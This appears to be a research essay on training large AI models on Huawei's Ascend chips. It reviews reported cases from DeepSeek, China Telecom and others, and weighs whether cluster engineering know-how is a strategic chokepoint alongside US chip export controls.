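Three months later, the Financial Times and Reuters reported that DeepSeek, an important customer, could not complete a successful training run for its planned R2 model on Ascend. The story, which SiliconANGLE relays in *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), is based on three unnamed people.

After the United States stopped exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Chinese authorities reportedly told DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek had persistent technical problems and did not complete a successful training run, even with a team of Huawei engineers on site to help. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference, where the engineers had more success.

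There is little evidence that software was to blame. SiliconANGLE's headline mentions faulty chips, and the article says some analysts suspected unstable chips and slow links between them. Ritwik Gupta, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who was not part of the project, pointed to the software, which Gupta said people thought was inferior to Nvidia's. The article does not say how many chips DeepSeek used, how far the runs got or what stopped them, so the cause could have been a software bug, a bad link or a weak chip.

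The model may also have been late for other reasons. The Financial Times cited slow data labelling, which prepares examples for the model to learn from. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told employees that R2's progress was disappointing and wanted more time to improve it.

If the account is accurate, it shows that a skilled team with the chip maker's help can fail to switch to Ascend quickly. DeepSeek's engineers had trained V3 efficiently on weakened Nvidia chips, so they knew how to work around hardware limits. But the company had hoped to release R2 in May, only a month after the export ban, which left little time to rewrite kernels and check the results.

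Huawei trained a model of similar size to DeepSeek's on Ascend chips, so the chips were probably capable of such a run. The difficulty may have been in getting DeepSeek's model and training program to work on them. Gupta expected Huawei to solve its "growing pains" eventually.

### China Telecom's TeleChat3, December 2025

By the end of 2025, the state-owned phone company China Telecom had trained mixture-of-experts models on Ascend with Huawei's help. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 105, 438 and 1,119 billion parameters. Training the largest used 8,192 chips.

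The chip count and model size are impressive, but the account claims a high MFU without giving a figure. It also does not report how long the runs lasted, how often they stopped or how well the models score on benchmarks.

Ascend chips save power by lowering their clock speed when they run many very short operations. A mixture-of-experts model runs many of these when it sends tokens to experts and collects the results, so the chips slowed down during training. Engineers changed the rule in the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, and this raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips.

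A customer would have struggled to find and fix this alone, because the rule was in Huawei's firmware. Nearly a third of the paper's authors work for Huawei, which suggests that the two companies cooperated closely.

Monitoring software also slowed the run because its regular queries to the chips competed with training. Changing how the servers manage memory access raised throughput by another 3–5%.

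Before one run on thousands of chips, engineers saw the model's prediction error change very differently during training on two kinds of hardware. They gave both the same data and starting parameters, and the first forward pass matched but the backward pass did not. They then compared intermediate values and found that the frameworks handled weight decay differently. Weight decay shrinks parameters slightly at each update to keep them from growing too large. Fixing the inconsistency made the results agree.

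Software now does some of the planning that the team's engineers used to do by hand. They needed about seven days to find a good layout for the 438-billion-parameter model, and a planning tool reduced this to half a day. On 4,096 chips, each training step took 39.97 seconds with the tool's layout, compared with 40.08 seconds with the best manual one.

### An image model and other Chinese chips

Models trained on Chinese chips in 2026 also include GLM-Image, an image generator that the Chinese company Zhipu AI trained on Ascend, and LongCat-2.0-Preview, from the delivery company Meituan. Image generators are usually much smaller than frontier language models, so GLM-Image is weak evidence about training across thousands of chips.

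LongCat-2.0-Preview is harder to classify because its chips are described only as "domestic," and several Chinese companies make AI chips. It should not be counted as evidence about Ascend unless its developers name Huawei's chips.

Moore Threads, one of Huawei's Chinese competitors, has a cluster of 10,000 of its own GPUs. That is more chips than China Telecom used for TeleChat3, but a cluster can run many separate jobs, so its size does not prove that anyone has trained one model on all of it. Moore Threads also has its own software, and kernels written for its GPUs would not run on Ascend.

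### Post-training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, June 2026

In June 2026, a team from Huawei and three Shenzhen research institutions announced that it had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to a Shenzhen government post cited by Feng. The team updated all the model's parameters, which requires far more memory than updating only a few of them.

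The developers report an MFU of 34% after much kernel work, and they give unusually detailed evidence of the model's quality. They specialised it in operations research, which turns practical problems such as scheduling deliveries into mathematical ones that a computer can solve. Its average score on four tests rose from 70.2% to 77.3%, with four attempts allowed per problem.

The model kept its general abilities. Its score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from 70.0% to 86.7%, equivalent to solving five more problems. Its score on a Chinese-language knowledge test fell slightly, from 93.9% to 93.1%. These results are good evidence that the calculations were sound, because seriously wrong gradients would probably have damaged the model.

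They provide much less information about stability over a long run. The detailed record in *SLAI T-Rex* covers an 800-step training run of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a smaller model, on 128 chips. The run finished without skipping any steps or producing invalid numbers, but it was too small and short to show how a cluster of thousands of chips would behave.

Post-training also starts from a model that already works. DeepSeek had done the expensive pre-training, and the Shenzhen team needed only about 10,000 examples for its main fine-tuning stage. The project showed that outsiders could run the backward pass of a difficult new model efficiently on Ascend, though Huawei again took part.

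### Xing4.1-Preview, November 2026

China Telecom's next large model provides better evidence about pre-training. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), from the company's Xingchen AGI Lab, describes a model with 285 billion parameters, of which each token uses 17 billion. The lab pre-trained it on 8,192 Ascend 910C chips with Huawei's MindSpore framework. *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company then released the parameters as Xing4.1-Preview.

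The number of chips alone does not show that the cluster ran for weeks. If the lab used 10 trillion tokens and reached an MFU of 30%, 8,192 chips would finish in about six days, or about 18 days at an MFU of 10%. These estimates assume six operations per active parameter for each token and leave out the extra arithmetic in attention. China Telecom has not published the number of tokens, the MFU, the length of the run or its interruptions, so the actual time could be well outside this range.

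There are also no benchmark scores yet, though the developers say they will publish them with the official release. But anyone with enough hardware can download the model and test it, including on Nvidia chips, so its quality should soon be much easier to judge than that of a model outsiders cannot use.

The lab does give detailed measurements from a 1,024-chip test cluster, using sequences of 262,144 tokens. With a four-stage pipeline, a training step took 36.4 seconds. The engineers then replaced the pipeline with sharding inside each supernode, much as Meta shards its models within groups of GPUs. This cut the step to 31.8 seconds. (The paper's summary calls this a 16.1% gain in throughput, but the step times imply about 14%.)

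The engineers next sped up the optimizer, Muon. One of its calculations needs a whole grid of parameters, but sharding leaves each chip with only a slice. At first, every chip in a group assembled the grid and repeated the same calculation. The engineers instead assigned each grid to one chip, which did the calculation and sent the others their slices of the result. A step then took 28.9 seconds.

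The largest gain after that came from the sparse attention. A small network called an indexer, which has its own training objective, selects which earlier tokens to attend to. The software had been keeping the indexer's intermediate results until the main backward pass. Calculating its gradients immediately, layer by layer, freed memory, avoided repeated work and cut the step time to 24.5 seconds. With all three changes, the same chips processed about 1.5 times as much text as with the original pipeline.

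Interference from background programs became a much bigger problem on the full cluster. If a background program occupies a CPU when it needs to launch its chip's kernels, the kernels start late and delay the whole training step. Reserving CPUs for training raised throughput by 1–2% on 512 chips and by 5–10% on 8,192. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern with TeleChat3, with gains of 1–2% in small tests and 10–15% in large ones.

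### DeepSeek's plan for V5

DeepSeek reportedly plans to try pre-training on Huawei's Ascend chips again, this time with its V5 model. 东方财富网's *国芯训练国模！DeepSeek下一代大模型计划用昇腾芯片训练* (2026) attributes the plan to several people in the supply chain and says that DeepSeek has so far used the chips mainly for inference. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) attributes it to STAR Market Daily, a Chinese financial newspaper. The two articles appeared within a day of each other and may come from the same reporting, so they do not necessarily confirm each other.

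According to Li, the Ascend 950 would be the core hardware for DeepSeek's training in 2027. A successful run would be important evidence that Ascend's software is ready, because DeepSeek is one of China's leading developers and reportedly failed on Ascend in 2025. The plan alone does not prove this. Shan and Patel explain that DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing power it needs, so it might choose Ascend even if Nvidia's chips were easier to use.

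Huawei's main performance figure for the new system is also hard to interpret. 快科技 reports that the Ascend 950 supernode achieves 45% utilization, about 1.8 times the industry average, which would make the average 25%. The article does not name the model or explain how utilization was measured.

If the 45% is a training MFU, it would be excellent for a large mixture-of-experts model, since Pangu Ultra MoE reached 30% on older Ascend chips, but unremarkable for a dense model, since Pangu Ultra exceeded 52%. The figure might also include repeated calculations or come from inference.

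Even if the 45% figure were well documented, it would not show how well several supernodes work together. The version 快科技 describes holds at most 1,024 chips, and a frontier training run would probably need many times more.

### How quickly developers are learning

The table compares the main cases. "Not public" means that the developers or news reports have not given a figure.

| Date | Model | Stage | Ascend chips | MFU | Evidence of quality | Who reports it |
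|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Pangu Ultra MoE, 718 billion parameters | All stages | About 6,000 | 30.0% | Similar to DeepSeek-R1, by Huawei's assessment | Huawei |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek R2 | Unsuccessful training | Not public | Not public | No finished model | Unnamed people |
| December 2025 | TeleChat3, up to 1,119 billion | Pre-training | Up to 8,192 | "High" | No scores in the training report | China Telecom and Huawei |
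| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion | Post-training | At least 1,000 | 34.2% | Better scores in operations research | Shenzhen team with Huawei |
| November 2026 | Xing4.1-Preview, 285 billion | Pre-training | 8,192 | Not public | No scores yet, but open to outside tests | China Telecom |

The clearest progress is that more organizations have trained models on Ascend. In May 2025, the best evidence that this was possible came from Huawei's own model. By late 2026, China Telecom had pre-trained two generations of large models on Ascend, and a research team had adapted a model that DeepSeek designed. Huawei took part in much of this work, so it is still unclear how well a customer could train a model without its help.

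Some lessons have also carried over from one project to the next. Huawei's simulations for Pangu Ultra MoE favoured fewer, wider layers, because Ascend chips are much better at large matrix multiplications than at moving data. A 61-layer design trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. China Telecom chose wide, shallow designs for TeleChat3 and again for its latest model, where 45 layers gave about 10% more training throughput than 60. It also reused what it had learned about reserving CPUs.

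Judging by the published figures, efficiency seems to have improved more slowly. MFU for large mixture-of-experts models rose from 30% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, but the models, chips and kinds of training differed. Tuning within each project brought much larger gains, which suggests that the second team still had to do much of the tuning itself.

China Telecom's largest runs did not grow between the two reports. The peak speed of 8,192 Ascend 910C chips equals that of about 6,200 H100s, less than two fifths of the cluster Meta used for Llama 3 in 2024. Meta has since trained on 100,000 GPUs, so the Ascend runs in the table provide no direct evidence about training at that scale.

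A national chip shortage cannot fully explain why the runs were this small. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 supernodes, and if each has 384 chips, together they contain at least 47 times as many chips as China Telecom used. But these machines belong to many customers and also handle inference, so perhaps no single developer could gather enough of them for a larger run. Unreliable hardware or missing skills could also have limited the runs, and the published accounts do not show which of these factors mattered.

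We would learn much more from a long pre-training run on Ascend with figures as complete as Reflection AI's for Beam. China Telecom is already using Ascend to train trillion-parameter models in the same series as Xing4.1-Preview, so it may soon have a larger run to report.

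## How organisations acquire the know-how

China Telecom could apply lessons from one training run on Ascend chips to the next. An organisation without such experience has to learn from papers and open-source code, hire people who have the know-how, get help from a chip maker or cloud provider, or build up experience on smaller runs.

### Published papers

Chinese companies have published some of the most detailed accounts of training on large clusters. ByteDance has described its training system, failure records and recovery methods, and DeepSeek, Huawei, Ant Group and China Telecom have written about their own clusters. Meta and Nvidia publish at a similar level of detail. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about the problems in GPT-4.5's training comes from a recorded discussion among OpenAI staff.

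A good paper explains a method and shows what is possible. *SLAI T-Rex* reported nearly tripling MFU on Ascend 910C chips, which showed other teams that the open-source recipe had not reached the chip's limit. But papers often appear long after a method is first used. ByteDance had used ByteRobust, its fault-handling system, for more than a year before describing it in October 2025.

Wan and colleagues describe ByteRobust in unusual detail, so it is a good test of how much a team can learn from a paper. For example, the system treats a fivefold jump in the loss as a sign of a fault, and it starts an investigation if network traffic stops for ten minutes. A competent team could build something similar from the paper, but it would have to work out a lot for itself.

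| Part of the system | What the paper gives | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm thresholds | Limits for jumps in the loss, repeated network alerts and stopped traffic | Limits for chip temperature, lost packets and low chip activity |
| Spare machines | A rule: keep enough for 99% of cases | A record of how often the reader's own machines fail |
| Software | The design of about 40,000 lines of code | The code, and replacements for ByteDance's internal scheduler and database |
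| Hardware tests | The order in which to run them | Correct reference results for the reader's own chips and model |
| Code changes | Urgent ones go in at once, others wait for the next failure | A way to decide what is urgent, and people to examine code that the system has undone |

The rule for spare machines shows why a published number may not suit another cluster. ByteRobust kept four spares for 1,024 machines, which implies that about one machine failed per day. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. If each interruption took one server out of service, the same rule would require seven spares. At the failure rate of Meta's less reliable research cluster, it would require 13. With only four spares, a team would run short on about one day in 11 at the first rate and on most days at the second.

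Other gaps depend on the hardware. More than a third of ByteDance's incidents appeared as CUDA errors, which do not exist on Ascend chips. A team using Ascend would have to learn from experience which of Huawei's error codes mean a machine needs replacing.

### Why written instructions may not be enough

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a similar problem in *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. The parts were fairly cheap, and anyone who had built one before could make a simple version in a few days.

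Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that had a working laser. Four of the 12 knowledge transfers Collins traced involved people moving for a long period.

Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contained "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But openness did not solve the problem, because the builders didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found these electrodes impossible to make, while an American laboratory used pieces of aluminium banister rail with complete success. In two cases, people failed to learn from someone who had all the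 details but had never built the laser.

Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, calls one cause of such failures "mismatched salience", where the expert does not realise what the learner needs to hear and the learner does not know what to ask. Cluster engineers can have the same difficulty. Few would have thought to mention Python's memory clearing in a description of a cluster before someone traced slow training to it.

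The comparison works less well for software, because engineers can copy the program itself, whereas someone with a description of a laser still has to build one. An engineer who downloads a kernel gets even the details its author never thought to explain, and can test automatically whether it gives the right results. Collins notes that "turnkey" packaging can replace tacit knowledge in this way.

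The comparison fits the physical cluster better, because cables, temperatures and individual chips vary from site to site. Even there it has limits, since Collins acknowledged that a new experimental field was probably an unusually favourable case for the argument.

### Open-source code

Open-source code therefore gives a newcomer more than papers do. Huawei built its training software on Nvidia's Megatron, and other developers can now use the kernels DeepSeek has released for Ascend.

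Organisations that download code still have to do much of the tuning themselves. Most of the speed in the *SLAI T-Rex* project came from improvements that the open-source recipe did not include.

Code also needs maintenance. Argonne's engineers had to merge and test an update to their training library almost every day. A team that only copies a working version will gradually fall behind.

### Hiring people who have done it

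Few organisations have engineers with experience of the largest runs. Probably at least five, all American, have trained on more than 30,000 chips in one job: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Meta has published the most detailed account of such a run, and Salpekar and colleagues write that models since Llama 3 have used 100,000 to 200,000 GPUs. Google has not said how many chips it used for Gemini 2.5, but the total would have passed 30,000 if it used at least four of its TPU pods. OpenAI and Anthropic have access to large enough sites. ByteDance's run on 12,288 GPUs is among the largest that a Chinese company has documented.

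Engineers take some of this experience with them when they change jobs. Meta's paper on 100,000-GPU training has 23 authors, two of whom list only other employers, the start-ups Thinking Machines Lab and Genesis Molecular AI. In September 2026, 雷峰网's *独家丨前腾讯混元预训练负责人姚星丞，加入Thinking Machines Lab* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Thinking Machines had also hired Yao Xingcheng, who had led language-model pre-training at the Chinese company Tencent.

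People have also moved from American to Chinese companies. *姚顺雨之后，又一名前OpenAI研究员加入腾讯* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in December 2025 and Yonglong Tian about half a year later. Tian then took charge of models that combine text with images and other media, according to TechNode's *Former OpenAI researcher Yonglong Tian named Tencent Hunyuan multimodal head* (2026). But Tian specialises in computer vision, and the improvements that 郑 credits to Yao concern training data and product design. These moves are therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies gained skill in running clusters from American ones.

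Such movement is better documented within China. In about a year, nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's Seed team, which develops the company's main AI models. Roughly 30 of them went to Tencent to work on AI infrastructure, data and visual computing. A smaller group joined Alibaba, partly to improve its training infrastructure. These figures come from Chinese media reports summarised in ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026).

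Core training and infrastructure specialists at leading Chinese labs commonly earn 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) or more a year after three to five years of work, according to the same article. Companies pay this even though anyone can read ByteDance's papers, which suggests that the engineers offer something that isn't in the papers. A recruiter estimates that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford heavy pre-training, so engineers have few places to gain this experience.

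Chinese labs also train many people themselves. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that Chinese labs asked technical applicants for 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at American labs. Among advertisements that state a figure, the gap is smaller, at 3.4 years against 5.5.

For some jobs, specific experience matters more. A ByteDance advertisement gave priority to people with experience of large-scale training who had optimised software for Ascend chips or those of Cambricon, another Chinese chip maker. Tao (2026) reports in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that DeepSeek opened about 150 engineering posts in September 2026 for people with two to ten years of experience. But the posts were mainly in online services, data and systems for AI agents, so they are weak evidence of demand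 for training skills.

A new employee can't bring everything. The monitoring software, the failure records and the colleagues who know the rest of the system stay behind.

### Help from chip makers and cloud companies

A chip maker's engineers can fix problems that customers cannot see, such as the firmware rule that slowed China Telecom's Ascend chips. Where export rules allow this kind of help, it can save a customer months.

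Having the chip maker's engineers on site may still not be enough. DeepSeek reportedly could not train R2 even with Huawei's engineers there. The engineers presumably knew the chips well but had never trained DeepSeek's model. They may have been like the people in Collins's study who knew all about the laser but had not built one.

A developer that rents a cluster can avoid learning some of the work. The cloud company can test the network, replace broken servers and keep the cooling running while the developer concentrates on the model and training software. If the developer later builds its own data center, it lacks the skills that the cloud company provided.

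Several Chinese start-ups have been recruiting staff for data-center work. Wu and colleagues found that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, wanted someone to coordinate rented computing with its own data centers. Its competitor MiniMax was recruiting people to help build data centers and keep them reliable. DeepSeek has sought staff to plan, build and test data centers, with posts in Beijing, Hangzhou and Ulanqab, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek Expands Hiring for AI Data-Center Infrastructure* (2026).

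### Practice on real runs

ByteDance begins pre-training with a small run that has fewer replicas, so that engineers can test changes to the training method cheaply, and then scales up. Wan and colleagues warn that the settings that work best in small tests are often not the best at full scale, so the engineers keep improving the code during the main run.

During two ByteDance jobs on 9,600 GPUs, tuning raised MFU by 25% for a dense model and 58% for a mixture-of-experts model. The second gain was equivalent to adding about 5,600 GPUs. Some of the improvement was planned, because the engineers deliberately started with a simple version of the code, but they still had to do much of the tuning on the full cluster.

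Reflection AI's figures for Beam give an idea of how much computing time such learning takes. Pre-training took 21.9 days, but would have taken 18.3 if effective training time had been 92.3% throughout, as it was in the last stretch. The difference is about 530,000 GPU-hours. Some of this may have been lost to bad luck, and other companies can now avoid part of the loss by copying the fixes that Reflection AI published.

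### How quickly newcomers can start

The best-known fast start is xAI's. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, and it is now part of SpaceX. Nvidia announced in October 2024 that it and xAI had built xAI's first Colossus cluster, with 100,000 GPUs, in 122 days. They used an existing factory building in Memphis. Training began 19 days after the first rack arrived.

xAI used its money to buy the chips, the construction work and close attention from Nvidia. Its founding team, recruited from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and its experience training models on smaller clusters also helped. Even so, xAI released Grok 3, its first major model trained on Colossus, in February 2025, about seven months after the cluster's first training job in July 2024. Without figures for MFU and effective training time, outsiders can't tell how much of the cluster's capacity xAI wasted in those months.

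Learning a new type of chip can take longer. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It agreed to use Trainium in September 2023, when Amazon announced a large investment in Anthropic. Its engineers wrote low-level kernels for the chips and worked with Amazon on the software. In October 2025, Amazon announced that Anthropic was using a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips.

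Even with money, skilled staff and the chip maker's cooperation, Anthropic needed about two years to reach this scale. But Amazon also had to finish and manufacture the new chips and build the data centers in that time, so learning to use the chips may have taken much less than two years.

Using several kinds of chip also creates extra work after the software first works on them. In August 2025, a change to Anthropic's code triggered a hidden bug in the compiler for Google's TPUs, which made some of Claude's answers worse. The same change could work on the other chips, so engineers have to test each type separately.

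### AI agents as a source of skill

AI agents can now do some of the work that companies used to need kernel specialists for. When Chen and colleagues had an agent tune a training program on the Ascend 910C, it saved almost twice as much time when it could see how the H100's compiler had improved the same program.

This suggests that agents can pass on know-how as well as replace it. An organisation with well-tuned Nvidia code could use an agent to apply many of the same ideas to Ascend, even if none of its engineers had written an Ascend kernel before.

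AI agents are well suited to optimising kernels because they can test a kernel in seconds and measure whether it is faster. There are far fewer chances to learn from a hang that occurs once a week on a cluster of 10,000 chips, and each experiment is expensive.

Agents can also write down what they learn, as the one in *SLAI T-Rex* did with its tuning techniques. An organisation can keep these notes and give them to a new team immediately, whereas an engineer needs years to gain such experience and takes it with them when they leave.

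However, notes are also easier to steal than experience, as Lohn (2026) says in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China. Lohn, who leads a research team at Georgetown University, lists tacit knowledge about training among the things China may want to steal.

Lohn's main example is the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. A thief with the designs would still struggle to keep one running, because that takes decades of experience held in engineers' minds. As companies reorganise their work around AI agents, they record more of this experience in digital form, where hackers can copy it.

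The testimony describes a general risk and gives no example of anyone stealing know-how about training clusters. But stolen alarm thresholds, failure histories and records of past investigations would fill many of the gaps in ByteDance's paper. They would be most useful to a thief with similar hardware, because many of the error codes and failure rates would be wrong for a cluster with different chips.

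## Judging whether know-how is a separate chokepoint

Know-how is a chokepoint only if a rival needs it, few organisations hold it, a replacement would take a long time to develop, and the holders can deny it to others. The machines that print the finest patterns on chips meet all four conditions. ASML, a Dutch company, is their only supplier, and the Netherlands has kept them out of China since 2019. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) calls this the clearest example of export controls working.

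Cluster know-how is harder to judge because it takes many forms, from public code to the habits of experienced engineers. It also may not be a separate chokepoint from chips. If engineers can learn some of it only by running large clusters, chip controls already limit what they learn.

### How much a lab loses without it

Every lab needs some skill to train on thousands of chips, so the practical question is how much computing a less skilled lab loses. Suppose two labs train the same model on identical clusters. One reaches an MFU of 30% and an effective training time of 80%, so it gets 24% of the cluster's peak. The other reaches 45% and 97%, or about 44% of peak. The first lab does 55% as much work as the second and would need 1.8 times as many chips to match it.

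Estimates of the chip gap between the United States and China are much larger. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 113,000 working Ascend chips. That is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or roughly 7% of Colossus 2. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia.

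Feith, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, cites a wider gap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips and Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000.

| Comparison | Advantage of the stronger side |
|---|---|
| Engineering of the two labs in the example | 1.8 times |
| Nvidia's leading chips and Huawei's best, per chip (Feith) | 5 to 8 times |
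| Colossus 2 and Horinger (Cottier and Bye) | About 14 times |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's total output (Somala and Bye) | About 25 times |
| US and Huawei output in 2026 (figures cited by Feith) | 43 to 111 times |

The 90% range for the Horinger estimate is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, which would make Colossus 2 between 8 and 31 times as large. Even if the better lab in the example ran Horinger and the weaker one ran Colossus 2, Colossus 2 would still do 7.5 times as much work by the central estimate.

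Huawei's output also understates what Chinese developers can use, because they have foreign chips too. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power, which implies a total of about two million. US output in 2026 equals about 17 million H100s, counting each B300 as 2.5 H100s, or eight to nine times China's total. The comparison is rough because it sets one year's production against an older stock, but the gap is still far larger than the one in engineering.

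A rival may also need less of the skill than the largest American runs require. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on only about 2,000 GPUs. Feith warns that Chinese labs also use distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek's approach and distillation both get more from a small run, but a lab that depends on distillation needs someone else to build the stronger model first.

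### When a run never finishes

The 1.8 in the example holds only if both labs finish their runs. A run that keeps crashing, or that trains on wrong gradients for weeks, may produce no usable model, however many chips it uses. On this view, a lab needs a minimum level of know-how before its chips are useful for training at all.

DeepSeek's reported failure to train R2 on Ascend chips is the main example. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) also reported that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model, but argued that R2 would already have appeared if China had been able to make enough chips. The case could therefore reflect a shortage of hardware as well as a lack of skill.

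Since then, China Telecom has pre-trained large models on Ascend, so the threshold is not a permanent barrier. Its main cost is time, which makes it possible to compare it with the chip gap. The capacity of the largest data center has been doubling every seven months. If that continues, a lab that spends d extra months getting its first run to work falls behind by a factor of:

cost of delay = 2^(d/7)

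A six-month delay sets a lab back by a factor of 1.8, the same as the difference in engineering between the two labs. A two-year delay sets it back by a factor of 11, close to the gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger. The threshold objection is therefore serious if crossing the threshold takes years, but much less serious if it takes months.

### Weaker chips need more skill

A developer with weaker chips needs more of them for the same work, and more chips mean more failures. In *Huawei's Interconnect Bet*, Liao describes Huawei's strategy as turning the gap between individual chips into a systems engineering problem. That makes engineering skill more valuable to Huawei's customers than to Nvidia's.

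Cottier and Bye rate the Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and the B300 at about 2.5 H100s, so it would take about 330,000 910Cs to match the peak speed of 100,000 B300s. The implied gap of 3.3 times per chip is smaller than Feith's because such ratios depend on which chips and number formats one compares.

If both kinds of chip failed as often as the GPUs in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, once per 83,000 chip-hours, the B300 cluster would stop every 50 minutes and the Ascend 910C cluster every 15. If each cluster lost 10 minutes of training per stop, effective training time would be 80% on the B300 cluster and 34% on the Ascend cluster. Meta's newer recovery method, which keeps healthy replicas training, would raise these figures to about 93% and 76%. This know-how would therefore increase the B300 cluster's output by a sixth and more than double the Ascend cluster's.

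Without such a method, adding chips eventually makes things worse. If N chips fail once per A chip-hours in total, and each failure stops the whole cluster for R hours, then:

work done ∝ N × (1 − N × R/A)

This is largest when N = A/(2R), the point at which the cluster loses half its time. With the same failure rate and 10-minute stops, that happens at about 250,000 chips. A cluster of 910Cs, however many chips it had, could then never do more work than about 38,000 B300s running without interruption. A B300 cluster of the same size would do 3.3 times as much before it reached its own limit. Huawei has not published a failure rate for Ascend, so the true numbers could be quite different.

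For now, a shortage of chips keeps most Chinese developers well below this range. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Those chips are equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, less than two thirds of Colossus 2, and they belong to many owners. China Telecom's runs used 8,192 chips. At Meta's failure rate, a cluster of that size would stop about every 10 hours and lose less than 2% of its time to 10-minute restarts.

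Meituan may already have completed a larger run. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* notes the company's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Even at that scale, restarts would use up only about 10% of the run. Chinese developers therefore have little immediate need for methods designed for 100,000 chips, but they also get few chances to develop them.

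### Who has the skill

Probably only about five companies, all American, have used more than 30,000 chips in one training job. At that scale, the know-how clearly meets the test of being held by few companies.

Know-how is not a separate chokepoint at around 10,000 chips. ByteDance has documented runs of that size on Nvidia GPUs, and Huawei and China Telecom have come close to that size on Ascend chips.

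Leading supporters of chip controls do not claim that China lacks able engineers. Feith told the Senate that it has world-class ones. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* in September 2025 that China had talented AI engineers, power and capital but lacked hardware. People who want stricter chip controls have a reason to stress hardware, but the published record of Chinese training runs supports them on this point.

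### How long a replacement takes

Software is the strongest evidence that the skill is slow to replace. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It predicts that for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. But it also predicts that they will manage on Chinese chips at a higher cost, so the software is a handicap rather than a complete barrier.

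Chhabra and the interviewer, Jordan Schneider, thought a determined country could overcome it. Schneider pointed out that Google and Anthropic had only commercial reasons to move beyond CUDA, whereas Chinese companies also have their head of state telling them to.

The comparison is encouraging for China, but it doesn't suggest a quick switch. Even Anthropic took about two years to reach a very large Trainium cluster, though not all of that time went into learning to use the chips. DeepSeek's switch to Ascend may take about as long, since it reportedly tried in 2025 and plans to try again in 2027.

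Published kernels and AI agents are probably shortening these times, but neither gives engineers much practice with failures across 100,000 chips, so that part of the skill may remain slow to acquire.

### Whether the holders can withhold it

A company can keep its failure records and internal tools private, but nobody can withdraw a paper or program that others have already copied. Americans also cannot stop Chinese companies from teaching each other.

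The chip industry offers a close precedent. In October 2022, the United States restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese chip factories. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says that American toolmakers had to remove their service engineers immediately, while foreign competitors had to remove only staff with US passports. By early 2025, Japan and the Netherlands still had not restricted the servicing of machines already in China. Japanese and Dutch companies argued that if they stopped servicing the machines, Chinese engineers who had trained on them would quickly take over the work.

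Know-how for making memory chips also reached China through people. Patel and colleagues attribute the rapid progress of CXMT, a Chinese memory maker, partly to engineers it hired from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. Foreign toolmakers also taught it parts of the manufacturing process. If governments could not contain knowledge held by a handful of companies, they would find it harder to contain skills spread across many AI labs.

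Practice is easier to deny, because it requires a large cluster. Chip controls restrict it without any rule about knowledge.

### What US law covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers most US export controls on civilian products. Its rules cover technology as well as goods. Technology here means information necessary to develop, produce or use an item, so sending a manual or explaining a design can require a licence.

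The rules also apply to conversations inside the United States. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's country of nationality. This is called a deemed export. The rule covers engineers on temporary work visas but generally not permanent residents.

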